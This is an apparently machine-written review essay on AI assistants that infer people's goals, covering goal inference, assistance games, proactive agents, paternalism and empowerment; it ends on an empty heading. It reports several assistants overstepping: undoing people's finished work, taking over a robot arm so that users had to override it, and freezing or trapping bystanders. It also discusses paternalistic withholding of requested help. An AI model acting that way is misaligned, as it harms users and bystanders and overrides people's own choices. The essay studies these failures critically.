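Watch-And-Help (Puig et al., 2021) tests whether a program can watch a recording of someone doing a household task and then help that person reach the same goal. The most successful helper picked the goal it rated most likely and planned only for that one. Such helpers can do harm when they pick the wrong goal, for example by undoing work the person has already finished.

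*NOPA* (2023) took away the recording, so the helper had to work out the goal while the person was already busy. There were 661 possible goals, such as setting a table for three or putting certain items in the fridge. NOPA repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** A neural network compares the home now with the home at the start and proposes 20 goals.
2. **Filter.** For each proposal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something outside the predicted plan, NOPA drops the proposal. When no proposals remain, or the 15 steps are over, the network makes 20 new ones.
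3. **Plan.** NOPA looks for a useful subgoal, such as getting a plate to the table, that many of the remaining proposals share.
4. **Undo.** If NOPA has picked up something that nobody seems to need, it can put it back.

To compare subgoals, NOPA uses roughly this formula:

value = p × (steps the person would need − steps the helper needs) − steps the helper needs − penalty for disturbing the home.

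Here p is the share of proposals that include the subgoal, and the difference in brackets counts as zero if the person would be quicker. Suppose 18 of the 20 proposals involve a plate, with 9 putting it on the kitchen table and 9 on the coffee table. The person would need 35 steps to deal with the plate and the helper 10. Before the penalty, handing the plate to the person is worth 0.9 × 25 − 10 = 12.5, and putting it on the kitchen table is worth 0.45 × 25 − 10 = 1.25. NOPA therefore hands it over and lets the person decide where it goes. The penalty also explains the undoing, because returning a spare fork to its drawer brings the home closer to its starting state, which counts as a gain.

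In the main experiment, a planning program played the person in two apartments that were new to the helper. NOPA achieved a higher speedup than any of the baselines. One baseline pursued only the goal the network rated most likely, as in Watch-And-Help. Another, which inferred no goal and chose subgoals that would suit many goals, gave little help. Removing NOPA's filtering step reduced the speedup considerably. Removing the undoing step hardly changed the speedup but caused 11% more unnecessary changes to the home. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 129%, so the task took less than half as long.

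Ten people then played the part of the person in 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. NOPA again outperformed the single-goal helper and one that chose a goal at random. Its speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the program, although ten episodes are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Since the single-goal helper also assumed a goal, these results mostly support considering several possible goals at once.

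### Combining instructions with actions

NOPA inferred people's goals only from their actions, but people who want help usually say something. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to guess which gem a human–robot team was after in a puzzle game. Half saw the human's instruction to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door, and half saw only the movements. The instruction made people's guesses faster and more certain. A model that combined instructions with inverse planning gave answers that correlated with people's at 0.96.

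*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) turned this model into an assistant called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions a few of the important steps. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such plans and calculates how likely they are to produce both the person's actions and their words. A language model estimates how likely someone is to phrase a given step in those words. If the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS fetches three of each.

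If an assistant that reasons this way has stood still so far and treats that as part of the person's plan, it may conclude that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by inferring the goal only from what the person does and says.

In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two. Only one leads to both of the likely goals, the blue gem and the green gem. CLIPS opens that door because it averages over the possible goals.

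Across 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the 100 people who judged the same puzzles. A version that ignored the person's actions gave it 0.55, and one that ignored the instructions gave it 0.31. Plans were 26% and 68% longer with these two versions than with CLIPS, and about 55% longer with assistants that carried out instructions literally, with no model of the goal. The results in 25 household tasks were similar.

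In all of these tests, the person being helped was simulated and followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. This probably made CLIPS look better than it would with real people, who don't always have a plan for their helper. The researchers also wrote the puzzles and instructions themselves, to cover situations in which context matters.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which is feasible for four gems but not for all the things a person might want to build. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled this problem in a version of the video game Minecraft. One player builds a house from a blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks but not the blueprint, which could show any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The two share a score, which makes this an assistance game. They gain a point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly and lose a point for each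 mistake.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The score was also noisy, because it depended partly on the other player and because even a sensible guess about the house would sometimes be wrong.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the result and value of each move. An assistant can't calculate these directly, because it isn't given the blueprint or the person's next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both. For every position in the grid, the network estimates how likely each type of block is to be there in the finished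 house.

The search then simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each step it tries a promising action for the assistant, draws a likely action for the person and calculates the expected points. If the network assigns an 80% probability that a position needs stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At 40%, the same action is worth −0.2 points, and the assistant would do better to wait or work elsewhere. Some actions are safe even when most of the house is still unknown, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it. After each batch of games, the researchers retrain the network on the true blueprints, the person's actions and the assistant actions that ranked highest in the search.

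In the tests, the assistants worked with two simulated people on houses that were not in the training set. One simulated person imitated recordings of human players, and the other combined imitation with planning and built about as fast as real players do.

| Simulated person | Assistant | Person's actions | House completed | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 200 | 71% | – |
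| | PPO | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| | PPO after much tuning | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| | AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 245 | 90% | – |
| | Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 90% | 2% |
| | Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 90% | 3% |
| | AssistanceZero | 179 | 93% | 26% |

The drop from 245 actions to 179 is a 37% speedup, counting only the blocks that the person placed or removed. In the first set of tests, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had already learned what it could from the search. But the assistant stopped helping when they removed the part of the network that stores earlier moves, apparently because the current state of a half-built house doesn't reveal enough about the goal.

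The two imitation assistants compared with AssistanceZero represent common ways to train AI systems. One predicts the person's next action, much like software that completes a programmer's code, and the other copies an expert, much like a chatbot in its first stage of training. But the second learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, whereas AssistanceZero could practise on simulated people for as long as the researchers liked. Developers of language models have far more examples, so this comparison doesn't rule out imitation as a way to produce a good helper. Chatbot developers also train on human ratings, but the researchers didn't test that method because people would struggle to rate a single action, such as a step to the left.

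Simulated people that only tried to maximise their reward, including one close to softmax choice, predicted real players' actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. Those that only imitated real players predicted the next action much better but built too slowly, because their small errors added up. Models that combined the two approaches came closest to human speed, and assistants trained with them generally helped most. The combined models were based on recordings of only five people.

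Sixteen other people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove the other extra blocks.

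### Learning to infer goals without labels

AssistanceZero learned about goals from the true blueprints, but nobody has a record of what people in real homes were trying to do at each moment. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models to infer goals from behaviour alone. After watching someone, the model lists a few possible goals with a probability for each. It then earns the reward

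reward = Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q log q,

where q is the probability that the model gave to a goal, and the sums run over the goals on its list. The first part rewards goals that are plausible and explain the behaviour. The second part, the entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

The kitchen example shows why this works. After the woman takes one step to the left, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.73 that she wants tea and 0.27 that she wants a snack. A model that reports these probabilities scores −0.69, compared with −0.81 for reporting 50–50 and −1.01 for reporting that tea is certain. The model scores highest when its probabilities match Bayes' rule, even though it is never told what she wanted. In a simple block game, a planning program calculated how well each goal explained the actions. In the household tasks, a much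 larger language model estimated this. Once trained, the small model gives its answer in one step, without using the planner or the larger model.

The table shows the speedups when different models supplied the goals. In the block game, the person wanted to put two of eight objects next to each other. The household tasks came from NOPA's test environment, but the set-up differed, so the speedups aren't comparable with NOPA's.

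| Model that infers the goal | Block game, simulated person | Household, simulated person | Household, 12 real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| The same model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

In the block game, GPT-5.2's and Gemini-3-Flash's guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Some of the gap between these models and MindZero may come from the instructions, though. Zhang and colleagues specified in MindZero's instructions, but not in the other models', that the person always fetched the nearer object first. The large models also had to answer without reasoning first, because the helper had to act in real time.

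The trained model's speedup in the simulated household fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when it could output only one possible goal instead of several. When training omitted the entropy term, which guards against overconfidence, the speedup fell to 5.2%.

The 12 real people were students who each completed four household tasks on a computer. MindZero training improved the small model's results on all four tasks. Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better still, but Zhang and colleagues found that its lead was not statistically significant. The standard errors they report match the variation between the four task averages, so the comparison seems to rest on only four data points and could have missed a real difference. All the models passed the goals they inferred to the same planner, which weighed them by probability and chose what to do, as NOPA's planner did. The experiment therefore compared how well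 different models infer goals and did not test whether an assistant needs to infer them.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

A person who steers a robot arm through a whole morning has a series of goals, and which goals are plausible changes along the way. Fu and colleagues track the person's goal with a particle filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden that changes over time. The filter keeps a set of guesses, called particles, gives more weight to those that fit the latest evidence, and regularly replaces the set. In their system, the particles are the goals that the language model proposes. Once the person has opened the oven, for example, putting food in it becomes a likely next goal.

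The arm's movement blends two commands:

movement = α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command).

At first α is 0, so the person has full control. When one goal's weight passes 0.8, α rises to 0.1, which is low enough that the person can still override the robot at any time. The system also caps each goal's weight at 0.95 so that it can still revise its estimate of the person's goal.

The 12 people who tried the arm also used two other recent systems. CASPER also used a language model to guess the goal, but it settled on a single guess and then took over completely. It often guessed wrong, and people had to keep overriding it. SAPS used a large pretrained robot model and didn't need to infer the goal, because people told it their goal aloud. Even so, users complained that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 liked it least. In familiar tasks, Fu and colleagues' system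 succeeded more often than either of the others and took less time.

In new tasks, people had to steer the arm the whole way on the first attempt. The system then wrote code for each skill from their example, and by the third attempt every trial succeeded, compared with about 67% with SAPS. People repeated the tasks only with this system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Modeling the person's goals made the robot much better than other assistive robots, but compared with the plain joystick, it saved people effort but not time.

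### Language-model agents that offer help unprompted

The helpers in these experiments worked on one known task at a time. An assistant for programmers or office workers also has to decide whether the person wants any help, and people at work notice unwanted interruptions.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study of an assistant that made suggestions to programmers without waiting for a request. Fifteen people completed the study. Most (87%) found the feature easy to use, and one said the suggestions were usually exactly what they wanted. Others found the interruptions too frequent, and one wrote that "dismissing the dialog is annoying". The suggestions were most useful when the assistant understood the surrounding code, but some reviews of finished changes only described what the programmer had just done. People also disagreed about how often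 the assistant should make suggestions and how detailed they should be.

One way around this is to let people specify when they want help. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers set up their own AI partners. They chose broad events that could trigger a suggestion, then described the support they expected more precisely as the draft developed. The partners made 1,100 unprompted suggestions, which writers could ignore, use as inspiration or ask the partner to carry out. Writers valued them as a source of ideas and as a check on whether the draft still served its argument. One writer avoided having the AI write any text because he wanted suggestions that would push him to write more deeply himself. An assistant that assumed his goal was a finished document would have helped him less, even if it completed the document faster.

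*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) measured how often a simulated user accepted an assistant's unprompted proposals on everyday digital tasks such as handling email and meetings. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, played the user and could accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. Anthropic's Claude did best, with 72.1% of its proposals accepted at once and 7.8% rejected. In most of the remaining cases, the simulated user either looked for more information first or ran out of turns. Bad timing was a typical problem. If an assistant proposes a meeting when the user has seen only the first line of an email, the user has to read the email before deciding, but might accept the same proposal at once a minute later.

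These rates are encouraging, but a simulated user has no work to interrupt and doesn't get tired of proposals. An assistant can also achieve a high acceptance rate by offering help only in the most obvious cases. A full evaluation would also count the times when the person wanted help and got none. MindHelper, the household robot that tracks false beliefs, missed nearly two thirds of its chances to help.

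*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant for daily life that uses sensors to track what is happening around a person. Of the 20 people who evaluated it, 85% responded positively overall. But the same people had supplied the recordings for the project, and 90% had never used this kind of assistant, so some of the novelty may wear off. The participants preferred specific, practical information to general questions and suggestions. Their comments also showed that the presence of a relevant object is a poor reason to offer help. For example, someone who walks past a bookshelf isn't necessarily looking for something to read, so in inverse planning, walking past is very weak evidence of a goal.

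### Personal agents on sale

Companies now sell assistants of this kind to the public. OpenAI introduced its Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as agents that keep working after the user leaves, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and access to more than 4,000 apps. They can monitor a project and suggest or complete the next step. At first, OpenAI offered them only on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that they use a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On December 2, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan.

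The main competitor to OpenAI's Dots is Meta's Muse, which had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. The article also lists agents from Instinct, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. It finds many similarities between Dots and Muse, but these don't show how either agent decides that someone wants help.

OpenAI has published more about what a dot may do than about how it decides what to do. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The company reports that dots have become better at judging when to follow through and when to check in, and that they ask less often for permission they already have. Users still have to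 approve every purchase.

A dot can do what OpenAI calls proactive research when nobody has given it a task. According to the company's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can read the sources its user has connected and save private notes, but its research tools can't send messages, change content or control a browser. Users can adjust how freely a dot acts in other situations, but neither they nor the dot can lift these restrictions.

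These rules resemble the thresholds for acting and asking, but they depend on the kind of action rather than on how sure the dot is. Suppose that the right purchase is worth 4, the wrong one is worth −96, and asking reduces the value of helping by 1. Buying without asking is then better only if the dot is more than 99% sure, so a rule that it must always ask loses very little. Reading and taking notes disturbs nobody if the guess is wrong, so, privacy aside, the dot can do it even when it is unsure. The rules work less well for actions between these extremes, such as rearranging volunteers' shifts, because the right choice depends on how likely the user is to want the change, and the dot has to estimate that.

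### Does an assistant need an explicit model?

One position is that an assistant needs an explicit model of the person, which lists possible goals, gives each a probability and describes how people with those goals behave. The other is that large language models have learned enough about people to help well without such a model.

The part of the explicit approach with the best experimental support is tracking several possible goals and giving each a probability. NOPA did better than a helper with a single goal, and so did MindZero in the simulated household. The robot arm that tracked several goals did better than one that settled on a single guess. In the building game, the assistants that didn't predict the house barely helped. These systems infer goals in very different ways, so the advantage is less likely to come from a quirk of one design.

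The evidence for building the inference by hand is weaker. In the building game, simulated people who resembled the softmax model behaved quite unlike real players. AssistanceZero predicted goals with a trained network, and MindZero needed no handwritten account of behaviour for its household tasks because it used a language model to judge which actions made sense. Gemini-3-Flash had no special training, yet the goals it inferred led to the highest average speedup with real people.

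Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoToM, a method in which a language model proposes what someone may want and believe, and an explicit calculation then weighs the proposals. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On questions about people in a household, AutoToM raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 67% to 80% and GPT-5.2's from 65% to 77%. But GPT-5.2 reached 74% without AutoToM when it could reason before answering, which suggests that much of the benefit came from reasoning for longer. On questions about the block game, AutoToM helped GPT-5.2 slightly but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 68% to 47%, so an explicit method can make a capable model worse if it fits the task badly. AutoToM had to work from a written description of the grid, which may explain part of that drop.

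Supporters of learned assistants can add that the models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest, and that explicit methods still need someone to describe the task. Opponents can reply that Gemini-3-Flash did well only as part of an explicit system. It supplied the goals, and a planner with an accurate model of the home used them to choose actions. The competing systems that had no model of the goal at all were small and had little data. None of these experiments compared a leading language model helping real people directly with the same model made to list their possible goals first. That would be the fairest test, ideally in tasks such as programming, where no one can write down all the goals in advance.

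The two approaches may also be combined. *AssistanceZero* outlines how developers could train a language model in an assistance game played through chat messages. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over the whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and little reason to make unfinished work look finished. It would learn to handle uncertainty about the user's goals without being told how to represent them. The result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users, which made a large difference in the building game.

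Even if learned assistants turn out to be just as fast, an explicit list of goals makes mistakes easier to find. The robot arm of Fu and colleagues can detect when none of its listed goals fits the person's movements. Users of a dot can see which tasks are in progress, but Search Engine Journal reported that at launch they couldn't view or edit the individual memories it had saved about them. If a dot was wrong about what a user wanted, she could give it new instructions or reset it completely, but she couldn't look up the mistake and correct it.

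## How can one tell whether help did any good?

Speedup measures whether someone finished a task sooner, but help can succeed or fail in other ways too. A well-meaning helper may make no difference, or may leave the recipient worse off in the long run. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has taken up baking, and a helper kneads her dough while she answers the door. The bread will be ready ten minutes sooner, but if she started baking to learn how dough should feel, she has lost some of the practice she wanted.

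### Recognising a helper

The utility-adoption formula of Ullman and colleagues comes from a study of how people recognise good and bad intentions. Twenty adults watched clips of a large and a small figure in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small figure wanted to reach one of these. The large figure either wanted to reach one too or was trying to help or hinder the small one. It could push the small figure and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. Each scenario paused at four points for participants to choose the large figure's most likely goal.

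Ullman and colleagues tested two models against these choices. One used inverse planning, and the other used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, weighted according to participants' answers. The two did about equally well overall, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. But the cue model was much worse at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.67 for judgements about helping, compared with 0.86 for inverse planning. A helper may push someone along, clear the way or step aside, so no single movement is typical of helping. When the researchers fitted the cue model only to scenarios without a moving boulder, its correlation on scenarios with one fell to 0.42.

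In one scenario, the small figure was already close to the flower when the large one pushed it a step closer, then left for the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the inverse-planning model did not classify it as help, because in the model a helper would not spend effort on a push the small figure hardly needed. People seem to credit someone with good intentions more readily than the model predicts when the help achieves little. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are unlikely to succeed, which their formula can't explain.

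### Taking the helper away

In an example from Sarah Wu and colleagues, a child who wants to help with the shopping may slow her parent down. To tell whether the child helped, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without her. Wu and colleagues tested whether people make this comparison.

In each scene, a red figure has ten steps to reach a star. A blue figure, which wants to help or hinder red, can push or pull a box once. Red can't move boxes. The researchers' model infers blue's intention by inverse planning, then removes blue and simulates the scene many times. In each simulation, red sets off along its real path, may leave it at any step, and from then on plans its own route with occasional mistakes. The share of simulations with a different outcome shows how likely it is that blue made a difference. The model then predicts how responsible people will hold blue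 for the outcome:

responsibility = a + b × intention + c × difference.

Here intention is how sure people are, from 0 to 100, that blue wanted the outcome that occurred, and difference is how sure they are that the outcome would have changed without blue. In the first experiment, the best values were about 2.7 for a, 0.69 for b and 0.25 for c.

Suppose a box blocks a corridor leading to the star. Blue pulls it aside, and red walks through and arrives after seven steps. A second, open corridor would also have taken seven steps. Blue meant to help but didn't change the outcome, since red nearly always arrives in time in the simulations without blue. If intention is 90 and difference is 5, the formula gives a responsibility of 66. If the second corridor had taken twelve steps, red would have run out of time without blue. Difference might then be 95, which would raise responsibility to 89.

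In the first experiment, four groups of 50 people watched the same 30 scenes. One group judged blue's intention, another whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third how much effort blue had made, and the fourth how responsible blue was. The researchers used the first three groups' average ratings to predict the fourth group's.

The second experiment had 150 participants and 24 scenes, and its figures reasoned about each other. Red might wait if it expected blue to clear the way, and blue could exploit this. In one scene, blue picked up a box as if to help but then left it where it was, and red had to turn back and failed. The table shows how well different factors predicted responsibility in the two experiments.

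| Factors used to predict responsibility | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference | 0.74 | – |
| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A model with intention alone did almost as well as the full model in the first experiment, so the second experiment is better evidence that people consider the difference someone made. In the second experiment, difference had a weight of 0.55 and intention had a weight of 0.38. With these weights, blue's useless act in the two corridors would score 42 and the necessary one would score 92. But the full model describes average judgments better than individual ones. It was the best model for only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility in the second experiment,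 while a model with just one of the two factors was a better fit for the other 36.

The third experiment asked 100 people about pairs of figures that met twice. Red always failed at the second meeting. In some pairs, blue cleared a path both times, but red took another route the second time. In others, blue blocked red in the same way twice. Half of the participants saw both meetings, and half saw only the second. Those who saw both held red more responsible (73 against 44) and blue less responsible (50 against 60). Sarah Wu and colleagues explain the judgements of red with a different comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if red had learned from the first meeting what to expect of blue.

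These experiments measured responsibility, but nobody asked the participants whether blue's action had helped. Someone might hold blue partly responsible for red's success and still say that moving the box had not helped.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. If the second corridor had taken nine steps, red would have succeeded either way, so a test based on success would show no difference. Speedup would be 29%, because red would have taken seven steps with blue's help and nine without it. The result also depends on what the help is compared with. Removing blue leaves red alone, but a person without an AI assistant might ask a colleague or use a search engine, so the assistant deserves credit only for what it adds beyond that.

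Early AI models that could interpret images did badly on these scenes. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3, on 24 of the scenes. On a measure of agreement where people scored 0.93 with one another, the best model scored 0.19 for judging blue's intention. GPT-4V and Claude 3 struggled even to count the boxes, though no scene had more than three, so the problem may have been vision as much as social reasoning. All five models are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

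### When doing what someone asks is poor help

Fulfilling some requests would defeat their purpose. In an experiment by Martin and Olson (2013), an adult who wanted to pour water asked three-year-olds for a cup that was cracked. The children often handed over an intact cup instead.

Other requests make sense at the time, but granting them leaves the person no better prepared for the future. Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, model a caregiver who treats the learner as someone solving a POMDP, with beliefs that may be wrong. The caregiver chooses actions partly for how they will change those beliefs, and accepts a setback now if the new knowledge will be worth more later. For example, a parent might let a child lose a game to teach perseverance. As the model predicted, participants preferred improving the learner's knowledge to being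 efficient, but only when the knowledge would be useful in future.

Suppose, for example, that buying the traveller's ticket for her at the machine takes a minute, and showing her which way to insert the note takes three. If she is leaving the country tonight, the helper should buy the ticket. If she will use the machine ten more times and would otherwise lose two minutes each time, the lesson takes two extra minutes now and saves 20 later. The value of learning here depends on what the learner will need to do later, whereas the model of parents who take over from their children included learning in a fixed reward for the child's success.

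Psychologists have long known that an unsolicited offer of help can also threaten the recipient's self-esteem, especially if she considers herself competent. In research presented in 2025, 30 children with an average age of five and 30 with an average age of seven both expected such offers to upset competent people more than less competent ones. A helper should therefore count the insult among the harms of helping, and expect it to be greater for more competent people, who also need less help.

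Helping someone reach a goal can do harm if the goal is dangerous. In two other experiments from 2025, 80 American children aged four and five heard stories about parents who either helped an infant reach an object or stopped the infant from reaching it. The children approved of parents who helped with a safe object and disapproved of those who helped with a dangerous one. The older children also approved of parents who kept dangerous objects out of reach, but the younger ones were more likely to disapprove. The children's judgements were mixed when the goal was only moderately risky, even though they thought it unsafe.

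### The charge of paternalism

A helper that looks beyond the request can be accused of paternalism, that is, of putting its own view of what is good for someone above that person's own view. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, argues that people have to discover their values for themselves. An AI system that substitutes its own judgement may therefore disempower its users, however good its intentions. The charge is especially serious for a machine that learns only by watching people, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a machine can't tell a mistake from an unusual wish. A widely used assistant could also repeat the same misjudgement with millions of people.

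Giving the intact cup is easy to defend, because the adult wanted a cup only to hold water. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859) about a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him decide.

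An AI assistant usually has time to give a warning. It can mention the crack and let the adult choose, or tell a student that she would learn more by writing her own essay and then do as she asks. Neither warning takes the decision away from the person, but people would soon tire of an assistant that added one to every reply.

Defenders of looking beyond the request can also argue that obeying it isn't neutral, because an assistant that always gives complete answers affects what people learn. The charge of paternalism has little force when the person can't judge for themselves, as when an infant reaches for a knife. Sharma and colleagues accept that for a person in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. People may also want someone else to take charge, as when they hire a trainer to make them exercise. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deference leads to false beliefs,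 or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values, rather than objecting to deference itself.

These replies justify informing people, protecting those who can't judge for themselves, and respecting limits people set in advance. They don't justify secretly withholding help from a competent adult for her own good, because she then can't correct the helper if it is wrong.

### Helping without guessing the goal

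Another way to avoid imposing a goal on someone is to give her more control over what happens and leave the goal to her. Researchers measure this control as empowerment, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define for a state s as

empowerment(s) = max [H(final state) − H(final state | actions)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose a sequence of actions of a given length. The difference in brackets is the mutual information between her actions and the state she ends up in. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

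Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates several doors. Suppose a woman is in a corridor between two rooms. With both doors closed, she can only stay where she is, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With both open, she can be in any of three places, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening another door to one of the same rooms adds nothing. Outcomes she can't control don't add anything either. If she can choose among four floors with the buttons in a lift, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the lift takes her to one of those floors at random, whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero, even though she could still end up in four places.

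In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by blocks. A helper could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. Each type of helper had 100 trials.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two possibilities, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two possibilities, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
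| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Helpers that inferred the goal failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no further evidence, and both stayed stuck. A helper that increased empowerment would have cleared the block. But a real person would probably have complained, so the test makes goal inference look more fragile than it would be with real people. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since goal inference was faster whenever the helper had a short list of possible goals that included the right one.

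Calculating empowerment is too slow for most realistic tasks, so when Du and colleagues had people steer a simulated spacecraft to a landing site, they instead used the variance of the states that random actions led to. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed it successfully more often. The variance shortcut measures variety instead of control, so the broken lift could score as well as a useful one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that the shortcut is also hard to use in more complex settings and doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals. Its method increases "effective empowerment", the influence of the actions a person actually takes, which favours the states she is trying to reach.

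Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Their assistant, Empower, tries to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs people had written, then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.23, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

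In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. These figures suggest that programmers found it less of a nuisance, but they don't show that people wrote better programs. In simulations with another language model playing the programmer, the assistant more than doubled the share of difficult problems solved, compared with the best alternative.

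Empower also involves some goal inference, because a language model can predict the next line of a program only by picking up what the program is for. A predictable line can still be wrong for a programmer with an unusual purpose, which is when she most needs control.

More options aren't always better. Someone who has resolved to stop snacking may want a helper to lock the cupboard, even though this lowers her empowerment. Opening a balcony door raises a toddler's empowerment but puts him in danger. The definition counts reachable states regardless of how good they are, so a designer who relies on it has to account separately for safety and the person's long-term wishes.

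### When help for one person restricts another

Increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that other members of the team struggle to organise their own work. In the paper, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the whole episode than they would with a reference assistant. The reference assistant in the experiments acted at random.

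The tests used small grids with a user, a bystander, walls and boxes. Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant increases empowerment | Assistant infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
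| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander wanted to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements interfered with serving the inferred goal, whereas the other type of assistant expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to prevent those movements.

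The percentages depend on the random assistant used for comparison. In the last row, the random assistant presumably also froze the bystander at times, which would make it easier for a trained assistant to do better. The percentages also count how often a bystander lost control, not how much control they lost. The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response, whereas a colleague who could never book a room would eventually complain to the manager.

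Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone still has to decide how much each person's control should count, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check that decision against.

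### What happens to people who rely on assistants

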